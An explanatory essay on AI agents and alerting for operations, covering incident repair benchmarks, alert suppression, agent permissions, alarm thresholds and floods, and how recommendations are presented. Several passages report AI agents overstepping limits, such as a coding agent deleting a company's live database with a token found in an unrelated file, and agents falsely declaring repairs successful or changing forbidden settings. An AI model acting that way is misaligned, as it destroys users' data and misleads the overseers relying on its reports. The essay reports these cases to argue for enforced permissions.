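Repairing a failure takes different skills from diagnosing it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 broken systems in 3,000 trials. The agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 55% of the trials with usable records, but only 59% of the trials with these complete repairs passed. Some agents declared success before the service had recovered, and others made a further change that undid the repair. In 448 of the failed trials, the agent changed a setting it was not permitted to change. The paper also cites R2Act, a test in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed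 failures still received an invalid recovery action. A company could reasonably trust an agent's diagnoses well before it trusts the agent to act on them.

### How filtering becomes a decision

In an advisory system, suppressing an alert has the same result as leaving it unanswered, but nobody gets the chance to respond. A suppression rule is therefore in effect a decision, made in advance, to do nothing about every case it covers. If a rule suppresses a freezer alert, for example, the night manager can't act on it to save the stock.

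People who write such rules may not realise that they are making decisions. In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, the inventory service of an online shop became unreachable, so requests from the shopping cart failed. The inventory service reported no errors, but its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Two statistical methods looked for sharp rises, so they ranked this drop second to last among 373 measurements. One agent followed a procedure with no step for reading logs and wrongly identified the cart as the cause. Another inspected only the requests that services received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving any.

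The evidence was in the cart's log, where lines about refused connections rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. Agents that could choose what to read found these lines. This is a single case, and Bi and colleagues caution that they have not shown that fixed procedures cause the lower accuracy, but it shows how a reasonable-looking filter can remove the key evidence.

Ranking can hide an alert almost as well, because few people read the fortieth item on a list at 2 a.m. Linking and summarising alerts can also hide a problem. Suppose a thirteenth freezer in the store has a refrigerant leak on the night the breaker trips. If the system groups alerts by store and time, it will count that freezer as part of the power failure. The electrician resets the breaker, the manager closes the event, and the thirteenth freezer keeps warming. The same risk is a good reason for the Kiro team's rule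 about tickets, because resolving a ticket or lowering its severity changes only a record but can stop people from looking at the problem.

Companies can't solve this by showing people every alert. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports an interview with an executive at NeuBird, which sells an agent for managing incidents. Some of NeuBird's customers had been getting millions of alerts a day, and one sorted incidents in a chat channel with 900 people. Companies have to filter alerts and choose thresholds for them, but they can let people see what the filter is doing.

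Each suppression rule should have an owner, a stated reason and an end date, and the brief should include the number of alerts the rules have hidden. The delay a rule causes can also be estimated. Suppose the chain hides temperature alerts while a freezer defrosts, which happens four times a day for 30 minutes, or two hours out of 24. If compressors are equally likely to fail at any time, one failure in twelve will start while alerts are hidden. In those cases the rule delays the alert by 15 minutes on average and 30 at most, which is acceptable to the manager. A rule that mutes a freezer "until the technician has visited" has no such limit, and the technician may not come for a week.

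People also need access to the details that a summary leaves out. The Kiro agent posts a short message where customers can see it and puts the full details in a work log. The freezer brief could link to the unfiltered readings of every freezer in the store, including the thirteenth, whose compressor is still drawing current.

The brief should state how uncertain it is, and one way to estimate that is to repeat the diagnosis. When Bi and colleagues ran some of their set-ups three times on the same cases, each set-up using the weaker of two models solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not others. If the freezer system diagnoses the event three times and gets two different causes, the manager should see both. Agreement proves less, because all three runs might rely on the same outdated circuit list.

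The brief should also include each rejected explanation and the reason for rejecting it. If an entry reads "data link fault: rejected, door readings normal", a manager who knows that the door sensors use a separate link can spot the mistake. The CNCF post recommends a permanent record of the explanations an agent considered and rejected, the data it received, the policies in force, the model version, and the action and its outcome. Such a record lets a company reconstruct a bad diagnosis even after the software has changed.

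Finally, the system has to treat missing data as a possible fault. On a dashboard that shows only problems, a freezer with a dead sensor looks the same as a healthy one. Each freezer at the chain sends a reading every minute, so the system could raise an alert after five missing readings and display the time of the last one received. The program that checks for missing readings should run separately from the program that collects them, or one crash could stop both.

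### Why the limit belongs in permissions

A company can tell an agent to investigate without changing anything, but the agent's permissions determine whether it can still make changes. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, learned this on April 24, 2026.

Crane, the company's founder, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an API token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it also gave access to everything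 else in the account. A single request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that the deletion took nine seconds.

The project had explicit safety rules, and when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the ones it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rule it quoted did not cover this deletion. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them, whereas the agent deleted the data through a request to a hosting company. As Crane put it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." An instruction works only if its author has foreseen the action and the model obeys. A token that can't delete anything will block a deletion request even if either condition fails.

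*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms the request and the excessive access but differs from Crane's account on who was at fault for the access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, while the same deletion made through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

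Crane at first had to restore a three-month-old backup, and customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no bookings for. Railway later recovered the database, and both companies confirmed that the data was back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

It was not the first such case. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. Kiro itself was involved in an outage in December 2025. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the tool had deleted and recreated a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames a misconfigured role rather than AI, and a spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than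 expected". Narrower permissions would have helped whichever account is correct. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Experiments suggest that agents often exceed vague instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of models and coding tools on 2,208 instructions for maintenance tasks, with confirmation prompts switched off. The models were small or are now dated. Depending on the combination, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 67.9% of the actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

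Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They exceeded the proper scope most often on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, in 77.2% of runs, though this group had few tasks. One of these tasks was to silence a known alert, so an agent with permission to silence one alert might silence others too. Ji and colleagues recommend that the operating system block high-risk actions or require outside confirmation for them, regardless of the model's behavior.

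The Kiro team sets similar limits. Its unattended sessions get read-only access by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. The credentials are valid for one session and cover only the task the agent has declared.

At the freezer chain, the investigating software would have its own account. The account could read the sensors, the meter, the staff rota and the repair log, and send briefs. It could not operate a compressor, mute an alert, close an event or edit a suppression rule. The automatic compressor start would run under a different account with permission for that one command. The chain would also have to keep passwords out of any file the investigating software can read, since the PocketOS agent gained the ability to delete a database by reading a file. To test this setup, an engineer can use the software's account to send a start command to an empty freezer.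 The freezer's controller should reject the command regardless of the software's instructions.

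## Setting thresholds so that people can respond

The investigating software starts only when the detector raises an alert. So far, the alerts have been about freezers that were already getting warm, and most of the detector's proposals were right. The chain would also like to find compressors that will fail within days, as Walmart does with its refrigerated cases. These are harder to find because the signs are faint and few freezers show them.

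Suppose the detector also scores every freezer each morning on how likely it is to be developing a fault. The chain must choose a threshold. When a score exceeds it, the chain's maintenance planner gets an alert and spends ten minutes looking through the freezer's recent readings and phoning the store.

An alert is a hit if the freezer has a real fault and a false alarm if the freezer is healthy. If the detector raises no alert, either it has missed a fault or the freezer is healthy. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the chain needs a better detector or more evidence.

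### Why rare faults produce mostly false alerts

On a given day, ten of the 2,000 freezers (0.5%) have a developing fault. At a low threshold, the detector catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of healthy freezers, so it finds nine of the ten faults and also flags about 100 of the 1,990 healthy freezers. Only about 8% of the roughly 109 alerts are real, because healthy freezers outnumber faulty ones 199 to 1.

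That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If r is the base rate, d the share of real faults detected and f the share of healthy freezers wrongly flagged, then

PPV = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the detector. The same detector would have a PPV of 67% if 10% of the freezers were faulty, and 95% if half were. A company should therefore be wary of a supplier's demonstration in which half the test machines are broken.

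Even when only 8% of alerts are correct, a flagged freezer is about 17 times as likely to have a fault as one picked at random. But the planner will find nothing wrong 11 times out of 12, and might conclude that the detector doesn't work. The FAA chapter on automation recommends telling users in advance that false alarms are inevitable when the condition is rare.

At a higher threshold, the detector catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags only 0.5% of healthy freezers.

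| Per day | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 9 | 8 |
| Real faults missed | 1 | 2 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 10 |
| PPV | about 8% | about 45% |
| Work at ten minutes an alert | 18 hours | 3 hours |

The low threshold finds one more fault a day, at the price of 90 more false alerts and 15 more hours of work.

### A threshold based on costs

Whether that fault is worth the trouble depends on what it would cost to miss it. Let p be the probability that a particular freezer has a fault. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real fault and C the cost of acting on a false one. An alert brings in B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile when

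p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose each check costs $15 in wages and interruptions. Finding a fault early saves $1,500 on average, half the value of the stock, because the night manager would have saved the food about half the time anyway. B is $1,485, the saving minus the cost of the check, and C is $15. The threshold is 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1%. The planner should check any freezer with more than a 1% chance of a fault, even though most of those checks will find nothing.

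The 1% minimum applies to each freezer, not to the average of all alerts. Both settings have a PPV well above 1%, so the averages can't show which is better. The choice depends on the 91 alerts that only the low threshold produces. One of them (1.1%) is real, which is just enough to justify the lower setting. The extra hit is worth $1,485 and the 90 extra false alerts cost $1,350, so the low threshold is better by $135 a day.

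The threshold also depends on what is in the freezer. If it holds bags of ice, finding a fault early might save only $150, which raises the threshold to 10%. The chain can use a different threshold for each freezer, as long as the detector's scores are accurate probabilities. If freezers with a score of 1% have faults 3% of the time, the planner will miss faults that were worth checking for.

### More alerts than anyone can check

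The rule assumes that somebody will check every alert and that the hundredth check of the day costs no more than the first. If the planner has six hours a day for this work, they can make 36 checks. At the low threshold, the planner gets through a third of the alerts and, taking them in no particular order, finds about three of the nine flagged faults. At the high threshold, the planner checks all 18 alerts in half the available time and finds eight faults. The low threshold, which seemed to be worth an extra $135 a day, therefore finds about five fewer faults than the high one.

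Sorting the list by score makes the exact threshold matter much less, because the planner can start at the top and stop when time runs out. The first 36 freezers on the sorted list include all 18 that the high threshold would have flagged. But sorting works only for alerts that can wait. A night manager who gets alerts one at a time doesn't know whether a more serious one will arrive in five minutes.

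In both cases, $15 is too low for C. The planner could have spent the ten minutes used to check a healthy freezer finding a fault somewhere else, so C should include the value of that lost work. That value rises as the backlog grows, and the threshold should rise with it.

Figures from 2023 suggest that security teams had time for every real alert but couldn't tell which ones were real. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites the figures from Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks and so has an interest in making the problem look bad. Teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false positives. Taken at face value, this implies about 760 real alerts a day and enough capacity for about 1,480.

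Capacity also changes during a shift. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating it from the surroundings, using a submarine as their example. The sailor who watches for cyberattacks also helps run the combat system, and has less attention to spare when the boat is near the surface, surrounded by other vessels or manoeuvring often. Their design would raise the threshold for low-value alerts at such times. It would lower the threshold whenever the boat's outside communications were active, since an intrusion is more likely then. The system would log every alert it held back, and people would regularly review a sample.

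This is a proposed design, and the paper presents the link between surroundings and the quality of human review as an untested hypothesis. The freezer chain could still easily try a simple version, in which warnings about compressors that might fail next week wait until morning if the night manager is dealing with a power failure.

The chain can also gather more evidence before it alerts anyone. Suppose software compares the electricity use of each flagged freezer with that of the same model in other stores, and this second check confirms 95% of the real faults but only 5% of the false alarms. Of the low threshold's 109 alerts, about 14 would remain, and nearly two-thirds of those would be real. Using both checks would create less work than the high threshold and find slightly more faults. The calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are independent, which they won't be if both checks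 depend on the same faulty current sensor.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

The cost rule has another weakness, which extra staff would not fix. It treats the response to an alert as constant, but people who have seen many false alarms may respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue. At the low threshold, the planner gets nine real alerts a day instead of eight. If boredom or disbelief makes the planner overlook more than one real alert in nine, the chain finds fewer faults than it would with the high threshold and an attentive planner.

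Hospitals have long experience of such conditions. In the research that Conklin and colleagues cite, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings were invalid. At the upper end, only about one alarm in 170 was valid. Intensive care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes, and false alarms measurably slowed the response to real events. The alarm counts and invalid rates don't measure how many alarms the nurses ignored.

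*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes two responses to an alerting system: compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance, the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. A perfectly rational person would base compliance on the PPV alone, and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are free of faults.

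Raising the freezer detector's threshold increases the PPV from 8% to 45%, but at least 99.9% of unflagged freezers are healthy at either setting. A rational planner would take alerts less seriously at the low threshold than at the high one, but would have no more reason to inspect unflagged freezers.

Experiments suggest that people don't keep the two responses so separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that misses reduced only reliance, people's willingness to trust the system when it was silent. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, so people who had seen many of them were also less willing to act on an alert.

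*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared four groups flying simulated drones. One group had no automatic monitor for aircraft faults, one had a monitor that was always right, and two had monitors that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The results fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance. In similar drone experiments, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of aircraft faults. Misses were associated with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks, presumably because pilots who couldn't count on the monitor to alert them spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

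The evidence is mixed on how much the effects overlap. In an experiment with aids between 55% and 100% reliable, false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance, though false alarms affected compliance more and misses affected reliance more. People can also respond too much. In another laboratory task, students kept responding to warnings that carried no useful information, even after plenty of practice.

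These experiments used frequent faults and short sessions, so they can't show how a planner would respond after a year in which 11 of 12 alerts were false. The chain can find out by recording how long the planner takes to open each alert and how often real faults turn up in freezers whose alerts the planner dismissed. If response times lengthen while the workload stays the same, fatigue is a likely cause.

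Keeping reliable alerts separate from unreliable ones also helps. On the submarine that Conklin and colleagues describe, signs of an intrusion appear in the same list as warnings about outdated printer firmware and low disk space. The crew can fix some of the problems, but others have to wait for a depot, and some warnings are there from installation and never clear. A sailor who learns to ignore the printer warnings may stop reading the list. At the freezer chain, the planner's morning scores should likewise stay off the night manager's phone, because the manager would learn from them that most messages can wait.

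### What an alarm needs before anyone sees it

Refineries and chemical plants have rules for deciding which messages deserve an operator's attention. The International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineering association, published its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, updated it in 2016, and has begun a third revision. ISA also helped turn the standard into an international one, IEC 62682, whose current version is the IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). EEMUA, an association of companies that own and operate industrial plants, publishes its own guide, EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

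In this field, an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act, so the term is narrower than "alert". A message that requires no action from the operator shouldn't be an alarm. A message that the operator only needs to pass on to someone else could also go through a different system.

Engineers apply this test in a process called rationalisation. ISA guidance has them decide, for each alarm, the setting that triggers it, the consequence of ignoring it, the operator's action, the priority and the class of alarm. A company also needs to name an owner for each alarm, or nobody will notice when the defined response stops making sense. For the freezers, part of the resulting list might look like this:

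| Message | Response | Priority | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer warming, compressor stopped | Decide before the deadline whether to move the stock | High | Night manager |
| No readings for five minutes | Check the freezer with a thermometer | Medium | Night manager |
| Signs of a developing fault | Check the readings and book a technician if needed | Low | Maintenance planner |
| Technician booked | None, so the message goes into a log | None | None |

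A high-priority label is useful only if few alarms have it. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, recommends that about 80% of the alarms operators receive should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. It also lists limits on the number of alarms, taken from the standards and an earlier edition of EEMUA 191.

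| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

The average allows an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the readings recover before the next alarm. At that rate, a console would receive 144 alarms a day. At its low threshold, the freezer detector produces 109 a day, so it would meet the target but give the planner three times as much work as they have time for. The limits suit control rooms where someone is always on duty to answer alarms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust them.

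Meeting the limits also doesn't show that the alarms are real or that no important one is missing. Siemens (2021), which sells control systems, cites the Buncefield oil depot, where a tank overflowed and the resulting fire caused losses of $1.6 billion. A working level gauge or high-level switch could have warned the operator, but a company that judged its alarm system only by how few alarms it raised would not have noticed a problem with that tank.

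### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. By the usual definition, it starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The tripped breaker at the freezer chain caused a flood of 24 messages every ten minutes.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, there were so many alarms that operators became less effective at responding. The control panel's graphics did not give them the overview of the process they needed. Each alarm shows only that one reading has passed its limit. Operators had to compare readings from different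 parts of the plant to discover that the valve reading was wrong, and a stream of separate alarms leaves little time for that. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

A more recent accident shows how a flood of alarms can delay a response. On 20 September 2022, a cloud of vapour from naphtha, a flammable liquid made from crude oil, caught fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) examined the control system's records. According to its report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), one console received 3,712 alarms in the twelve hours around the accident, and the flood lasted for nearly all of that time.

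That evening, naphtha was flowing into a drum meant for fuel gas. At 6:10, an alarm warned that the level in the drum was high. The alarm was high priority and coloured accordingly, but 55 alarms arrived between 6:10 and 6:17 before a control room operator radioed the workers outside. One operator recalled "feeling very overwhelmed" as the alarms kept coming. The vapour ignited at 6:46.

Another alarm, the most frequent of the last 75 minutes, indicated a high flow into the drum from the overflowing unit, which was the source of the liquid. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve feeding naphtha into the overflowing unit stayed open until 7:04, almost 20 minutes after the fire began.

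Much of this flood was repetition. The console received 765 alarms from 203 sources in those 75 minutes, and six of those sources produced nearly half of the alarms. The CSB concluded that the refinery could have made the flood more manageable with two simple techniques from ISA-18.2, and that the operators could then have stopped the flow.

The first technique is a deadband, a gap between the level that sets off an alarm and the level that clears it. If a freezer alert starts at −15 °C and clears only at −17 °C, a freezer hovering around −15 °C produces one alert instead of dozens. The second is a delay, so that the alert starts only if the air has stayed above −15 °C for, say, five minutes. This prevents alerts when someone opens the door to restock, but it also makes every real alert five minutes late. Losing five of the night manager's 110 minutes matters little, but the same delay would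 be unacceptable for an overheating compressor.

Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. At Toledo, they could hide some alarms for up to 12 hours. As one tower filled with naphtha that evening, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms. Shelving reduces noise when the operator already knows about the problem and is dealing with it, but if the problem is still getting worse, shelving removes the reminder. ISA-18.2 therefore lets companies prevent operators from shelving certain safety alarms.

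Monthly averages would not have revealed the danger. The 1% target for time in flood allows 7.2 hours a month, which could all fall in one shift. The Toledo console met the ISA targets in most months of 2022. It averaged 9.5 alarms an hour the day before the accident and 254.5 on the day of the accident. The freezer chain's 25-minute flood would be less than 0.1% of a month.

A company should therefore examine each flood separately, including how long it lasted and its highest rate. For the period after a major upset, EEMUA 191 rates 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with". Above 100, operators will probably give up using the alarm system. At Toledo, the rate reached 281 in ten minutes. The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods to its standard, and the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA intends to do so. The CSB reports that the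 refinery now lists every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and that staff review each entry and decide what to change.

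## Presenting a recommendation so that it stays advice

An alert's wording affects how much of the decision is left for the night manager to make. Suppose freezer 1,140 is warming again at 2:10 a.m., and this time the backup compressor has failed to start. The system could send any of four messages.

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Attention only | Freezer 1,140 needs a decision from you before 4:00. |
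| Condition | Freezer 1,140 is at −13 °C and warming. The door is shut and both compressors are off. The stock will start to thaw at about 5:00. |
| Options | The condition message, followed by: You could move the stock, call a technician, or check again at 3:00. |
| Named action | Move the stock from freezer 1,140 to freezer 1,141. Start before 4:00. |

All four are advisory, because nothing happens until the manager acts. With the first, the manager has to find out what is wrong, think of possible responses and choose one. With the last, the manager could send two employees to move the food without ever learning what was wrong.

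A list of options can also narrow the decision. If the system has no record of a refrigerated truck parked behind the store, the list won't include it, and a manager reading the list at 2 a.m. may not think to use the truck.

### Flagging the moment or naming the move

*Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) compared the first and last forms in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles. The researchers also describe the experiment in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge). Everyone played full games. In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged those moments as important without suggesting a move, and in the rest the players had no help.

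Telling players which move to make improved their immediate decision most, but in the moves that followed they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Flags helped less than named moves at the critical moment but led to stronger play afterwards. Players did better with either kind of signal than with none. For experts, flags delivered over 70% of the benefit of named moves. Weaker players benefited less from flags, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if you can't find it. INSEAD Knowledge gives no figure for the decline after named moves, so a company can't use the result to calculate how many later decisions naming an action would put at risk.

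Chess is also an unusually favourable setting for advice. The AI's moves were highly accurate and its flags marked moments that mattered, whereas the freezer chain's search for developing faults produces more false alerts than real ones, even at the high threshold. A chess player can see the whole board, so a flag alone leaves out only the best move, but the night manager may be in another building and learns almost nothing from "needs a decision". The closest operational equivalent of a chess flag is therefore the condition message, which includes the readings with the warning.

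The decline matters only if the manager must make later decisions without advice. Discarding food usually requires no further decisions. The chess result is more relevant when twelve freezers lose power, because a manager could be making connected decisions until morning, including some that the system has no advice about.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that better play with AI help also doesn't show that the person adds anything to the AI.

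### When the recommendation is wrong

The icing experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), examined the effect of bad advice. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where ice had formed, and nine had a command display telling them how to respond. The aids were right 70% of the time.

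When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid. Their performance dropped most with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. In one comparison, the stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At those rates, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), so they would be better off without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. The groups were small, so the break-even point is uncertain.

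Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A likely reason is that someone who is told only the condition still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit. For example, a manager who reads that both compressors are off may realise that one of them is humming, but would have less reason to listen if the message were "move the stock".

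### Advice that the person can carry out

A correct recommendation can be bad advice for the person who receives it. For example, the best chess move may lead to a position only a very strong player can handle. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the move that gives the best result if the player then plays on as they usually do.

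Let V be the expected result if the person decides alone, and Q(a) the expected result if they take action a and then carry on as they normally would. If the system can step in only once, the gain from recommending a is

Q(a) − V

Suppose the best plan for the freezer is to sort the stock by product and divide it among five other freezers, which would save $3,000 of food. A simpler plan is to put whatever fits into the freezer next door, which would save $2,500. An inexperienced crew finishes the best plan in time on 60% of nights and the simple one on 90%, and saves nothing if it runs out of time. Q is then $1,800 for the best plan and $2,250 for the simple one. If the manager would save $2,000 on average without advice, recommending the best plan loses $200 and recommending the simple one gains $250.

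Narayanan and colleagues estimated V and Q for chess players by training a model on 256 million positions from online games. The model predicts how players of a given rating will move and how their games will turn out. In simulations with a single intervention, its recommendations led to more wins than those of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The advantage was over 2% for the weakest players and about 0.3% for the strongest.

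The researchers then had 20 people play 600 games, each starting just after a move chosen by one of three methods: Stockfish, the new method, or a model of ordinary human play. Players rated below 2,000 did significantly better after the new method's moves than after either alternative. At the lowest skill level, their win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher than after Stockfish's moves. Above 2,000, players did about equally well with the new method and Stockfish. A company should expect much smaller differences, because the researchers had selected positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20%, and the players could not refuse the moves.

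Stockfish did better when players got help more often. For the strongest simulated players, its moves were better once the program chose more than about 5% of the moves, while for the weakest, the new method stayed ahead up to about 50%. Someone who will also get help with the next step can attempt a harder plan. If the freezer system guided the crew through every stage of sorting and moving the food, the five-freezer plan might become the better recommendation.

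This work suggests another explanation for the uncharted waters effect. Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and an interrupted train of thought, but the best moves may also have led players into positions they couldn't handle. Withholding the answer would address reduced effort by keeping managers thinking, but managers who can't handle the situation a recommendation creates would need a simpler plan.

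### Before or after the person has formed a view

The system can also hide its recommendation until the manager has recorded a decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until the accountant has entered an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The proposal leaves open whether this protects people from bad advice or makes them cling to a bad first guess.

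Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether it matters if people make their own choice before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. The participants were 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Of these, 160 worked through 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of which were misleading, and the other 80 had no AI. Half of the AI group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

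When the recommendation was misleading, participants who had judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer. They were also much less likely to copy the misleading answer completely (odds ratio 0.40). When the recommendation was right, their odds of a correct answer were 0.82 times the other group's. That difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), but the interval is also consistent with a real drop in accuracy.

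Half of the recommendations in the experiment were misleading. If more of them were right, even a small drop in managers' accuracy on the right ones would matter more. Suppose managers who see the recommendation first decide correctly 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Based on Yan's odds ratios, those figures would change to about 88% and 56% if managers made their own judgment first. If the system is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is 85% with either order. If it is right only 70% of the time, judging first raises accuracy from 75% to 78%.

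People tend to stick to their first answers. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked chess players to evaluate positions, then let them revise their evaluations after seeing an adviser's. Weaker players lost more than stronger ones by keeping their own answer when the advice was good. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same tendency across ten datasets on tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. People adopted correct AI advice only 34% of the time when they disagreed with it, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

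Berger and colleagues therefore suggest not showing the recommendation to the first person. The person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In a simulation that recombined recorded judgments, this method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than advice, because the second person often made the same mistake. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

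The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. If a third of proposed discards at the freezer chain needed another $15 review, the average extra cost would be $5 per decision. If each error costs $3,000, cutting the error rate by 4.45 percentage points would save about $134 per decision. The chain would still need someone available by phone at night.

The manager and the AI each have to form a judgment before seeing the other's. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of AI as a first or second opinion for clinicians. Across the 58 cases examined, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it gave a second opinion, compared with 3% where it answered first. The freezer system should therefore store its recommendation before it receives the manager's answer. Otherwise, its agreement will be little evidence that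 the manager is right.

Making a judgment first also takes effort. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Other examples are the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" used in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did. They helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective versions also tended to frustrate users. The chain would do better to require this step only for discards, where the manager has to take the food's temperature anyway, than for every alert.

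### Defaults, confidence and explanations

A screen can push the manager towards one choice even if its text is neutral. If "Move the stock" is already ticked, accepting it takes one tap and anything else takes two or three. If the screen submits the ticked option after ten minutes, the system is no longer giving advice, because it acts unless the manager vetoes it. To avoid this, the chain can leave every option unticked, make each one take the same number of taps, and have the screen do nothing when time runs out. These choices matter most when the manager is in a hurry. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation under time pressure in a task similar to checking passports.

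Showing a model's confidence can help people decide when to trust its recommendations, as it did in a house-price estimation experiment cited in *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries for shoppers. It doesn't always help, as the Wikipedia experiment showed. *First Impressions* also cites an experiment in which people's trust was affected by both the accuracy they were told about and the accuracy they observed, so a manager who has seen the system fail three times this week is unlikely to be convinced by a label of "90% sure".

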